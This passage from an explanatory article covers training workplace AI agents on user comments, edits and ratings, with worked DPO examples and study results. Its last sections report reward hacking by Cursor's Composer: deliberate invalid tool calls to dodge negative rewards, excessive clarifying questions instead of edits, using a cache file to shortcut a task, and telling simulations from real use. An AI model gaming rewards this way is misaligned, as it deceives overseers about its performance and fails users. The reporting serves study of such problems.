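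The testers also share a vocabulary. Someone who types "VPN cert expired" doesn't test whether the agent understands "the internet thing won't let me in". People whose own team built the agent may forgive its faults, or they may report dozens of tiny ones because they want a good launch. Testers also know what the company is testing. If an email announces that the agent now files better tickets, they will file tickets and neglect other topics, such as parental leave.

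The company can weight comments by department, as it can with ratings, but there will still be no comments on questions that nobody asked the agent. Recruiting a few testers from every department would help more.

### One correction, from comment to pair

An employee in sales asks the staff agent how to claim for a taxi after a late meeting. The agent explains the procedure in 150 words and says the limit is $25. The employee clicks thumbs-down and writes: "Limit is $40 since March. Shorter please. And can I have it in French, it's for Luc."

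The company first links this comment to the log of the task. The log has to contain exactly what the model received, because both responses in the preference pair must share that context. The agent had retrieved both the current policy, with a limit of $40, and last year's announcement, with a limit of $25. The model relied on the wrong page, a mistake that training could correct.

If the search had returned only the old announcement, the error would have come from the search or the help pages, much as a routing component caused NVIDIA's failed answer about Canadian vacation days. A pair that favoured $40 would then train the model to contradict its source, and the model might keep answering $40 after the policy next changes.

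The next step is to sort the comment into a fact that holds for every employee, a personal taste and a request that concerns only this task. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) reports that only 47.9% of complaints from real chatbot conversations passed a similar test, in which a language model decided whether each complaint should apply to everyone who asks the same question. One that failed came from a user who had asked for a pasta recipe and then said that it should be vegan. A human reviewer checked 165 of the model's decisions, agreed with 86%, disagreed with 7% and didn't know enough about the subject to judge the rest. The share that passes may be higher for an office agent, because colleagues share the same policies and computer systems.

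Then a model revises the response. It receives the question, the two pages, the original response and the sentence about the limit, with an instruction to change nothing else. The revision is still about 150 words long and in English, but it gives the limit as $40. If the revision followed the whole comment, the pair would also differ in length and language, and DPO has no way to isolate the difference that mattered.

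A reviewer now compares the new figure with the policy and looks for errors the revision may have introduced. This check is much easier when the changes are small. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' annotators, who worked with long responses on many subjects, said they could not guarantee that a revision contained no new errors. The company can also ask the employee whether the revision is right, which it could rarely do with a member of the public.

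Finally, the company stores the context with the revision as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. It leaves the comment out of the context because the agent will have to answer the next question about taxis without it. Other methods keep more of the comment. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, places methods on a scale from training with the full critique in the input to reducing it to a single preference score. *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, which summarises two papers from 2023, criticises standard preference training for using only binary feedback and proposes learning from comments in ordinary language instead.

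The request for French needs no further action, but the company may want to remember that this employee likes short answers, which it can do without training. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024), a language model describes the preference behind each of a user's edits. The system stores each description with a numerical summary of the context. When a new task arrives, it retrieves the descriptions from the most similar past contexts and adds them to the prompt. Users can read and correct the descriptions, and the model stays the same, so the results of its safety tests remain valid. In tests with users simulated by GPT-4, this method needed fewer edits than the alternatives tested.

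### When "shorter, please" applies everywhere

Suppose the company acts on the request for shorter answers anyway and trains on 100 pairs about expense claims in which the shorter answer is preferred. These pairs contain no information about how long an answer on parental leave should be. A policy that shortens every answer can reduce its loss on them just as well as one that shortens only answers about expenses. Employees who ask about parental leave might then get two-line answers and miss a deadline.

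Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, measured this problem, which they call overgeneralisation. They collected 100 pieces of feedback that each applied only in certain situations, such as a request to answer Python coding questions with code alone. They tried several methods of incorporating each piece into a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and compared its responses before and after. Where the feedback applied, the score ran from −1 to 1 and was positive if the new responses followed it better. Where it didn't apply, they measured the size of the change in either direction, so the ideal score was 0. GPT-4 did most of the scoring.

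| Method | Score where the feedback applies (higher is better) | Change where it doesn't apply (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Imitating revised responses | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Imitating revised responses, with protected prompts | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO on relevant prompts only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
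| C3PO, the researchers' method | 0.56 | 0.15 |

DPO on its own did worst in both columns. C3PO uses the same preference pairs but adds examples of what should stay the same. For the request for shorter answers, it would work like this:

1. A strong model writes prompts where the feedback applies, such as "What's the taxi limit?"
2. It also writes prompts that look similar but should get the same answer as before, such as "How do I appeal against a rejected taxi claim?"
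3. The engineers add unrelated prompts from another dataset.
4. The current model answers all of these prompts, then revises its answers to the first group to follow the feedback.

The training objective has three parts:

loss = DPO loss on the first group + λ₁ · imitation loss on the unrelated prompts + λ₂ · imitation loss on the similar prompts

The DPO part uses the revised answers as the chosen responses and the original answers as the rejected ones. The imitation losses fall as the new model becomes more likely to reproduce the old model's answers. Stephan and colleagues used 960 similar and 960 unrelated prompts for each piece of feedback. The company would still have to decide where the feedback applies, but it could ask the employee whether short answers are always better or only on a phone.

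Training can also go too far where the feedback does apply. Let π⁺ be the model when it revises its answers to follow the feedback, and π⁻ the original model, which is also the reference policy. Stephan and colleagues show that if every chosen response comes from π⁺ and every rejected one from π⁻, the best policy under DPO is proportional to

π⁻(y | x) · (π⁺(y | x) / π⁻(y | x))^(1/β)

Suppose π⁻ gives a short answer 20% of the time and π⁺ does so 60% of the time. With β at 1, the best policy is π⁺, so 60% of answers are short. With β at 0.5, 90% are short, and with β at 0.1, the value used in the earlier examples, nearly all are. Real training usually stops before it reaches this optimum, but a low β can still make the model treat a mild request as a rigid rule.

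Newer models are probably better than this Mistral model at judging where an instruction applies, so notes in the prompt would be safer with them. Training a better model on the same 100 pairs wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because the pairs contain no information about parental leave.

### Three ways to train on an edit

Employees can also correct the agent's output themselves, as when one changed a draft ticket's priority and added a room number. Misra and colleagues treat the original context x, the agent's draft y and the edited version y′ as one data point. Each of the three kinds of training material in an edit has its own loss, which they average over all the edits:

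- **Supervised target:** minimise −log π(y′ | x), so that the edited version becomes more likely.
- **Preference pair:** minimise the DPO loss, with y′ as the chosen response and y as the rejected one.
- **Cost:** train a model f to predict the cost c of editing a draft by minimising (f(x, y) − c)². Then train the policy to minimise f(x, y) + β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) on its own responses.

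The normalized edit distance is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the draft into the edited version, divided by the number of words in the draft. If an employee changes "printer broken low priority" to "printer broken in room 214 urgent", the edit needs two replacements and two insertions. The draft has four words, so the distance is 4 ÷ 4 = 1.

To compare the three methods mathematically, Misra and colleagues assume that people edit consistently. For example, if the ideal policy is three times as likely to write y′ as y, people must be three times as likely to change y into y′ as the reverse. They also assume that every edit has at least some chance, γ, of producing the best possible response.

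Under these assumptions, edited responses are closer to the ideal than the drafts were, but part of the gap can remain, up to three-quarters of it if γ is 0.25. A model that imitates the edits perfectly will still have the remaining gap, and more data of the same kind won't reduce it.

DPO has no such limit, because it learns from the direction of the edit. With enough data, it can get arbitrarily close to the ideal, provided the data covers the kinds of response the new policy might give. The cost method doesn't need people to edit consistently. It works best when the original model already writes near-ideal responses fairly often and the costs follow a simple pattern. In theory, a company should train the model to imitate edits when employees correct drafts thoroughly, and use DPO when they stop at "good enough".

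Misra and colleagues tested this with a language model in the role of the user. This simulated user had a hidden list of style preferences for each kind of document and edited summaries and emails written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It applied either the whole list (a thorough user) or only some of it each time (a partial user). After training, they measured the average amount of editing on 200 new tasks, always with a thorough user.

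| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among trained policies during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation worked much better for summaries when the training edits were thorough, as the theory predicts. But DPO on thorough edits made the summaries worse than no training. Models trained with DPO, alone or in combination, also tended to repeat the same text until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off such repetitions for every method before measuring the costs. They did not test the cost method because it was difficult to implement.

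The system in the last row keeps several trained policies and mostly uses the one with the lowest edit cost so far, while occasionally trying the others. Its average edit cost was within about 0.08 of the best method's in all four settings. Training on both losses together did better on summaries, but it was 0.15 worse than DPO on emails with partial edits. All of these results concern style, such as bullet points or a casual tone. Employees who correct an office agent are often fixing facts, and the experiment doesn't show which method handles factual corrections best.

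### Chosen responses that the model did not write

In standard DPO, both responses in a pair come from the reference policy, but with an edit only the draft does. Misra and colleagues prove that the method can still be valid. The same pair can arise in two ways, because a person may change the draft y into y′ or the draft y′ into y. If q(y′ | y) is the chance of the first change, and we leave the context out of the notation, the odds of the first case against the second are

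π_ref(y) · q(y′ | y) / (π_ref(y′) · q(y | y′))

If people edit consistently, q(y′ | y) / q(y | y′) equals π*(y′) / π*(y), where q(y′ | y) is the probability that a person edits y into y′ and π* is the ideal policy. The odds that y′ is the correction and y the original, rather than the reverse, then depend only on the ratio of π* to π_ref for each response, which DPO also compares.

The model may be very unlikely to write what a person wrote. Suppose it would produce an employee's edited ticket, with its abbreviations and missing articles, once in a million attempts. After some DPO training with β at 0.1, the edited ticket has a log-ratio of +2 and the draft has one of −4. The margin is 0.6, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.437. But the model now writes the edited ticket only about seven times in a million, and the draft is 2% as likely as before, so it mostly writes other things, which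 nobody has judged. This may explain the repeated text in the experiment, though Misra and colleagues did not test that.

Adding the supervised loss helps because that loss falls only when the edited version becomes more likely. That fits the results for summaries, where the combination reduced the edit cost to 0.21. Another remedy is to have the current model rewrite its draft to include the employee's corrections, as in the taxi example. Both responses then come from the same model, so the policy can't lower its loss just by copying the way employees type.

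An employee's correction can add facts that the agent had no way to know. For example, an employee might add "room 214" to a ticket the agent wrote, when nothing in the agent's context contained the room number. Training on many such edits will teach the agent to invent room numbers. A reviewer should therefore check that every new fact in the chosen response was available to the agent. If the room number wasn't available, a better chosen response would ask the employee for it.

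Edits that a company collects without asking can be even noisier. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a developer of a code editor described saving the final code once a programmer has stopped changing the part the model was asked to predict. The developer called this data very noisy. One likely reason is that the final code also contains changes unrelated to the prediction. An IT ticket has the same problem if the company saves it only after a technician has added notes.

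### A university course that trained on its staff's corrections

In *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech (2025) tried a similar process with real people. Their users were teaching assistants who comment on students' homework in a large probability course. Like dogfood users, the assistants share a vocabulary and a stake in the result.

For each student's answer, the software suggested two comments, one from GPT-4o and one from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that the researchers were training. An assistant could pick one, edit one or write a new comment. Picking a suggestion gave one preference pair, while an edited or new comment gave two, because it counted as better than both suggestions. After each assignment, the researchers trained the Llama model with DPO on the new pairs, about 1,400 on average, and used the new version for the next assignment.

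Ten current or former members of the course staff then compared comments without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the DPO-trained model's comments 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2% of the time, and found neither suitable in the remaining 3%. They also rated the DPO model's comments as more insightful, giving them 3.13 out of 5 compared with 2.79 for GPT-4o's. An earlier version trained only to imitate past comments from the course scored 2.82, so the preference pairs seem to have made the comments more insightful than imitation alone did.

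This happened even though people had written most of the chosen responses. In the third round, the assistants wrote their own comment 69% of the time. Each of these comments produced two pairs, so at least 82% of that round's pairs had a chosen response that a person had written or edited. DPO on such pairs therefore doesn't always fail as it did with the simulated summaries.

The results from everyday use are harder to interpret. After DPO training began, the assistants picked the trained model's comments more often than GPT-4o's in each of the three rounds without technical faults. The shares were 27.5% and 13.8% in the last round, but only 16.3% and 14.8% in the third. In most rounds, the assistants still wrote more than half of the comments themselves. The problems changed with every assignment and a single assistant graded each problem, which could also have changed the shares. In the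 fourth round, a formatting bug hid the equations in students' explanations from the models, so the assistants were judging suggestions from models that had not seen all of the students' work. Because of faults like this, the log has to record what the model actually received.

The judges in the blind comparison came from the same course staff whose preferences the model was trained on. The study therefore shows that the model learned those preferences, which was the aim, but it did not measure whether students learned more.

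### How much do the comments add?

A company could ignore the comments and have a strong model answer the question again. Researchers disagree about how much using the content of the comments improves on this.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each request that had drawn a complaint, one from scratch and one based on the complaint. In one collection of conversations, a reward model scored the complaint-based answer higher in only 48% of cases when it was given the complaint, and in 19% when it wasn't. The 19% is weaker evidence against the complaint-based answers than it seems, because the complaint may say what the user wanted. If the complaint asks for a vegan dish, for example, a reward model without it has no basis for scoring a vegan recipe higher.

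The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new answers. They tested both models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed questions. The table shows the results of training on requests from *WildChat*.

| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
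|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| From scratch, random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| From scratch, requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Based on the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench but the worst results of the three training methods on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that the targeted data may help only with easier tasks, or that training a model to guess what users left unsaid may make it worse at following precise instructions.

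Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that comments are more useful than such results suggest, and that automated judges miss the improvement. They had Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B revise faulty responses with and without a comment. Some faults were errors that the researchers had planted in good responses, and others came from real conversations. One model checked whether each revision had addressed the complaint. Separately, a model judge compared the two revisions and picked one or declared a tie. The most important cases were those where only the revision written with the comment had fixed the fault, because a good judge should pick that revision.

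| Revising model and type of fault | Fixed without the comment | Fixed with the comment | Judge correct in decisive cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 43% | 78% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did worst on revisions by Gemini 3 Flash, a model closer to it in ability. If a model can't find an error without help, a similar model is also likely to overlook it when judging. Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked this by having Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B. Gemini 3 Flash was right 88% of the time when it could fix the error unaided, and 72% when it had needed the comment. At the invented company, an automated check might therefore reject the revisions for which the employee's comment was most valuable.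 A reviewer or automated judge with access to the policy page should do better.

Less detailed comments help less. Comments that explained how to fix the planted errors produced gains of 9 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 32 for Qwen3-8B. The gains fell to 6 and 17 points when the comments only pointed out the problem, and to 3 and 10 points when they only stated that something was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys.

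The evidence from real complaints is weaker than the table suggests. Human annotators checked a sample of the model's decisions about whether a revision had dealt with the complaint. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If chance alone would produce 60% agreement, a kappa of 0.24 means about 70% agreement. Some of the "decisive" cases may therefore not have been decisive, and some of the judge's apparent mistakes may have been correct. The checking model may also recognise a fix more easily when the revision echoes the complaint. The results for planted errors are more reliable, but those comments were unusually precise.

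A biased judge could explain why Liu and colleagues' reward model often gave higher scores to answers written from scratch. It is a weaker explanation for the drop on WildBench, where GPT-4 scored the trained models on new questions that were not tied to any complaint. A more likely cause is that the researchers did not separate general complaints from personal ones. If only 47.9% of their complaints applied to everyone, about 10,400 of the 20,000 training examples in each run answered a request that the user had not yet made. A model trained on many vegan answers to plain requests for pasta would learn to add conditions that users had not asked for, which fits the suggestion that it became worse at following precise instructions.

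But a later experiment used unsorted messages with better results. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models directly on what users wrote next, without generating revised answers or preference pairs. Their method computes the probability of each token in a response (a word or part of a word) twice, once in the original context and once with the user's next message added. The training signal for that token is

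log(probability with the message / probability without it)

Suppose the model gave "$25" a probability of 0.6 in the taxi answer, and 0.03 when it was also given the employee's correction. The signal is log(0.03 / 0.6), or −3.0, so training makes "$25" less likely. The correction barely changes the probability of most other words, so their signals are close to zero. A preference pair, by contrast, applies one judgement to the whole response.

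After training on about 14,000 real conversations, Qwen3-8B improved on all five reported benchmarks. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost about 1 point on a set of hard maths and coding tasks. Unsorted messages therefore don't always harm a model's ability to follow instructions. Either the newer models or the different training method could explain why these results were better than Liu and colleagues'.

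Don-Yehiya and colleagues sorted their comments and Liu and colleagues trained models, but neither group sorted comments and then trained a model on the revisions. The invented company could do both. After sorting its employees' corrections, it would train one model on revisions that used the corrections and another on revisions of the same responses that didn't. Employees from several departments would then compare the two models' results on new tasks.

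## Ratings of work done in many steps

A written correction explains what was wrong with a result but rarely identifies the step that caused the fault, because employees see only a few of the agent's steps. If an agent makes 20 decisions and gets one rating, engineers have to work out how much each decision contributed to the outcome. This problem is called credit assignment, and *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) describes it as still a central challenge in training agents that use tools.

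### One wrong call in six steps

Suppose an employee at the invented company writes that a laptop won't connect to the office network and that a client call starts at two. The agent takes six steps:

1. It searches the help pages for network faults.
2. It looks up the laptop's record, which shows nothing unusual.
3. It checks the list of outages, which is empty.
4. It asks whether the employee's phone connects, and the employee replies that it does.
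5. It files an urgent ticket with the facilities team, which looks after doors and heating, instead of the network team.
6. It gives the employee the ticket number.

The employee misses the call and clicks thumbs-down. Only the fifth step was wrong.

DPO needs a second trajectory for the same task. Suppose the current policy tries again in a test copy of the company's systems and files the ticket with the network team. The new trajectory becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one. The tools behave the same way under both policies, so their probabilities cancel, and the log-ratio of a trajectory is a sum over the agent's own actions:

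log(π_θ(τ | x) / π_ref(τ | x)) = Σ_t log(π_θ(a_t | h_t) / π_ref(a_t | h_t))

Here τ is the trajectory, a_t is the action at step t, and h_t is the context before that action. The DPO loss depends only on the sum, so an update lowers the log-probability of all six rejected actions with the same weight, which is 0.05 at the start of training if β is 0.1. This discourages the agent from choosing the wrong team, but also from checking for outages and asking a useful question. KTO doesn't require a second trajectory, but it also lowers the log-probability of all six actions.

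In DPO, the chosen trajectory offsets some of this. If the second attempt repeated the first four steps word for word and got the same results, the upward and downward pushes on those steps would cancel exactly. But the agent will usually word its search differently the second time and retrieve different pages, so every later step has a different context and the pushes cancel only partly.

With enough pairs, training's effects on harmless steps still average out. Suppose the agent checks the outage list in half of its attempts and the check makes no difference to the result. In 200 pairs, the numbers of chosen and rejected trajectories that include the check will typically differ by about 10 by chance. If the facilities mistake occurs in 5% of the rejected trajectories and none of the chosen ones, its gap is also 10. Training would then discourage the mistake about as strongly as it encouraged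 or discouraged the harmless check. With 20,000 pairs, the typical gaps would be 1,000 for the mistake and 100 for the check. Comparing whole trajectories is therefore much more useful to a company with millions of users than to one with 200 complaints a month.

Reinforcement learning with one reward per task has the same weakness. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that the usual calculation gives every step in a trajectory the same credit. In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), which trained agents to operate desktop programs, a single reward for success or failure covered up to 50 steps. The researchers found that reward too sparse and added a bonus for each new tool call that ran successfully and changed something. At the invented company, that bonus would have rewarded the facilities ticket, because the ticket system accepted it without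 an error.

### Leaving out the tools' text

Much of a trajectory is text the agent did not write, such as help pages and error messages. Suppose the agent wrote 400 tokens in the laptop task and the tools returned 3,000. If the training software treated the whole log as the agent's response, 88% of the tokens in the loss would come from the tools. Training would lower the probability the model assigns to the text of the outage list, which has nothing to do with choosing a team.

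Engineers prevent this with a mask. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains an agent to query databases, describes a mask that is 1 for each token the model wrote and 0 for each token a tool returned. The loss counts only the tokens marked 1. The tools' text stays in the context because later steps depend on it. Masking tool output is the usual practice, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and the model is still trained on its tool calls.

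*Tool-Star* (2025) tested training without the mask. A 3-billion-parameter model was trained by reinforcement learning to combine a search engine with a Python interpreter, and its reward quickly collapsed to −1. The paper contrasts this with earlier findings for single tools and suggests that feedback from several tools makes training less stable. The test used only one small model, but masking adds so little overhead that it seems worth using anyway.

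However, masking does not separate the wrong ticket from the five sound steps or remove the effect of luck. If a search times out in one attempt and works in the other, DPO attributes the whole difference in outcome to the agent's choices.

### Pairs that branch at the faulty step

If the company knows that step 5 was wrong, it can build a preference pair for that step alone. The context is everything up to the employee's reply about the phone. The chosen response is a ticket for the network team, and the rejected one is the ticket for facilities. Both responses have the same context, as DPO requires, and the model isn't trained on the first four steps.

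It is hard to tell which step went wrong. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic method that starts from successful expert trajectories. At each step, the model being trained proposes its own action and finishes the task from there. The expert's continuation is the chosen response and the model's is the rejected one. This limits the blame to the model's actions from that step onward, though a sound action at that step can still share the blame for a later mistake.

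To estimate the value of a step, engineers can run the rest of the task several times from that point and average the results. The estimate is noisy with only a few runs. Suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time after one action and 70% of the time after another. With five runs from each, the better action would have the higher average only half the time. The two would tie in 27% of cases, and the worse action would look better in 23%.

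Gao and colleagues therefore added a level between single steps and whole trajectories. A language model divides each trajectory into groups of actions with a common purpose, such as going to a fridge, opening it and taking out an apple. Each pair compares the expert's group with one of equal length that the model generated from the same starting point. Training begins with pairs of short groups in which one is clearly better, then moves on to longer groups and pairs closer in quality. Training on all three levels together outperformed earlier methods on three agent benchmarks.

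*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) describes another method, which finds states that several attempts at a task reached and compares what the agent did next. It beat ordinary trajectory-level training by more than 12% on simulated household tasks and more than 9% on a simulated shopping site. The method relies on states recurring, which happens often in such environments but less in office work, where two attempts seldom produce exactly the same conversation.

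For questions with a known answer, engineers can score each search separately. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment* measures how much the retrieved documents raise a model's probability of giving the correct answer. If adding the current policy page to the context raises the probability of "$40" for the taxi limit from 5% to 90%, the search that found the page deserves most of the credit. But most tickets have no reference answer.

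These methods also require an environment where an agent can repeat a task. An office agent that tries step 5 five times files five tickets, so the company would need a test copy of its ticket system and some way to judge each result. With only 200 complaints a month, it may be easier to have a reviewer read the logs and mark the first wrong step in each, which would take about 17 hours at five minutes per complaint. The first wrong step matters most because it often leads to later errors. Heule and Katz report in *Continually improving our agent harness* that failed tool calls stay in the context of Cursor's coding agent and make its later decisions worse.

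### A hint at the faulty step

Cursor has moved towards step-level feedback for Composer, its coding model. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor applies the final reward to every token the model wrote, including the summaries it makes when its context fills up. Cursor also adds separate penalties for certain poor tool calls, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished.

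Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes a training method the company added to correct individual mistakes. A trajectory can contain hundreds of tool calls, so one call to a tool that doesn't exist barely changes the final reward. Cursor's engineers insert a short hint just before the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and calculate the model's output probabilities with the hint. They then train the model without the hint to match those probabilities, at that step only.

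In the laptop task, the model might choose facilities 60% of the time and the network team 30%. Given the hint "facilities handles doors, heating and desks", it might choose facilities 3% of the time and the network team 95%. Training moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it. Like the method that Kleine Buening and colleagues used with users' replies, this needs no second trajectory. But a person or another model has to find the right step and write a correct hint. Cursor does not report how much the hints contributed to the finished model.

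### What NVIDIA's complaints could fix

When an agent consists of separate components, engineers can label each component instead of each step. NVIDIA's staff assistant has a router that sends each question to one of seven specialised parts. Other components then rephrase the question, search for documents, rank them, write the answer and add citations.

Shukla and colleagues went through the 495 thumbs-down ratings from the first three months and attributed 26 (5.25%) to the router. To estimate the share caused by rephrasing, they read 250 complaints by hand and extrapolated a figure of 3.2%, or about 16 complaints. They also report finding ten rephrasing errors among the 250, which would be 4%.

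Reviewers can easily assign a wrong label because errors cascade. When the router sends a question to the wrong part, the search finds nothing useful and the answer is empty, so three components seem to have failed. A reviewer has to check whether each component did its job with the input it received. This was difficult to automate: a language model flagged 140 routing decisions as wrong, but only 32 of them were. The paper gives the model's detection rate as 77%, which is hard to reconcile with those counts.

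The engineers added the 32 corrections to 729 other examples, removed duplicates, and used 60% of the remaining 685 to train a smaller router. To retrain the rephrasing component, they had a large model turn four real errors into 5,000 artificial examples.

| Component | Model | Accuracy | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router, before | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 96% | 0.26 s |
| Router, after | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 96% | 0.08 s |
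| Rephrasing, before | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 73.8% | 1.9 s |
| Rephrasing, after | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 77.5% | 1.1 s |

The new router is much cheaper to run than the old one but no more accurate. It clearly learned the task from training, since the same small model scored 14% without it. The rephrasing component did improve, but it was tested on about 500 artificial examples derived from the same four errors as its training data. Together, the two changes save about one second of a response that took about 12.

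Perfect routing and rephrasing would have addressed only 8.45% of the complaints, or about 42 of the 495. The paper does not break down the causes of the other 453. The actual changes probably had a smaller effect. Rephrasing errors on artificial questions fell from 26.2% to 22.5%. If they fell in the same proportion on real questions, about two of the 16 rephrasing complaints would disappear. The router's accuracy did not change, so there is no reason to expect fewer routing complaints overall, although it now handles the question about Canadian vacation days correctly. Shukla and colleagues do not report whether thumbs-down ratings became rarer after the release.

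They chose routing and rephrasing because these were well-defined faults that training could fix, which is reasonable for a first attempt. Finding out what caused the other 91.5% of complaints would have been a better way to improve satisfaction. Some of those complaints may need no training. Cognition, the company behind the code editor Windsurf, found that its agent had no efficient tool for looking up definitions in a program, so it built one and then retrained the model to use it.

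### Learning from what programmers do next

Cursor avoids the shortage of ratings by measuring what users do. Heule and Katz describe two measures. One, the Keep Rate, is the share of the agent's code changes that are still in the user's project after a fixed time. For the other, a language model reads the user's next message to judge whether the agent succeeded. If the user moves on to another feature, it probably did, and if the user pastes in an error message, it probably didn't.

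These signals exist for nearly every task, so they depend much less on which users leave a rating. The Keep Rate also helps with credit assignment, because it applies to particular changes rather than the whole session. A staff agent could use similar signals, such as whether a ticket stays with the team that first received it. In the laptop task, the transfer from facilities to the network team would point to step 5.

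Cursor first used such training on Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of the reward in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The trained version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before.

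Users judge each Tab suggestion within seconds. Composer's tasks take many steps, but Cursor trains it in a similar way. As Jackson and colleagues explain, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then runs stored tests to catch serious regressions and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. The signal is so noisy that each update needs a large batch of data, so a company with 10,000 tasks a month couldn't use this method.

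In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the share of agent edits that persisted in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives neither the starting values nor the margins of error. The first two measures are probably close to what the training rewarded, so the test is better evidence that the training worked as intended than that the code improved. This concern applies less to the faster responses.

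### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer also learned to exploit the way Cursor calculated rewards. At first, the engineers discarded examples that contained an invalid tool call. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward.

This can happen even if no broken call ever earns a reward. On a hard task, most valid attempts fail, and training makes them less likely. Because probabilities add up to 1, whatever never gets a negative score becomes more likely. If broken calls start at 5% and training halves the weight of everything else, their share rises to nearly 10%. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. The invented company could easily make the same mistake if it treated tool errors as technical faults and removed every task with one from its training data.

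The other reward hack involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so a bad edit could lower its reward, and asking a question avoided that risk. Composer increasingly asked questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits began to drop steeply.

A simple reward can teach an agent to keep asking questions instead of making an edit. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if not, while a question earns 0. If an edit has a 40% chance of being kept, it earns −0.2 on average, so asking scores better. The user may want a question the first time. But if the answer raises the chance only to 45%, an edit still earns −0.1 on average, and asking another question scores better. Tab was deliberately designed to earn nothing when it stays silent, but a programmer who has asked Composer for a change eventually wants the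 change.

Cursor modified the reward to stabilise the editing rate but has not published the new formula. One possible fix is to give a question the same reward as the edit that eventually follows it, and to count the task as failed if the model never makes the requested edit. Asking a question would then raise the reward only if it improved the result. Meta's thumbs models had the opposite problem and scored clarifying questions too low.

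### Would users notice?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users want their code to work, so they will object, and each hack becomes a bug report that helps engineers fix the reward.

In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one and then tries tricks to raise its reward. Tricks that depend on flaws in a simulation don't work on a real project. Users would also notice an agent that keeps asking questions and never edits anything.

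But Cursor's own example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the company says it caught the excess of questions through monitoring and does not mention complaints. Monitoring also works in simulations. When Cursor was training Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks, it used monitoring tools to discover that the model had recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file instead of working it out. In both settings, Cursor found the hack because it was tracking a measure other than the reward.

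Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. This is true, but it doesn't apply to reward hacking, where the reward fails to capture what users want.

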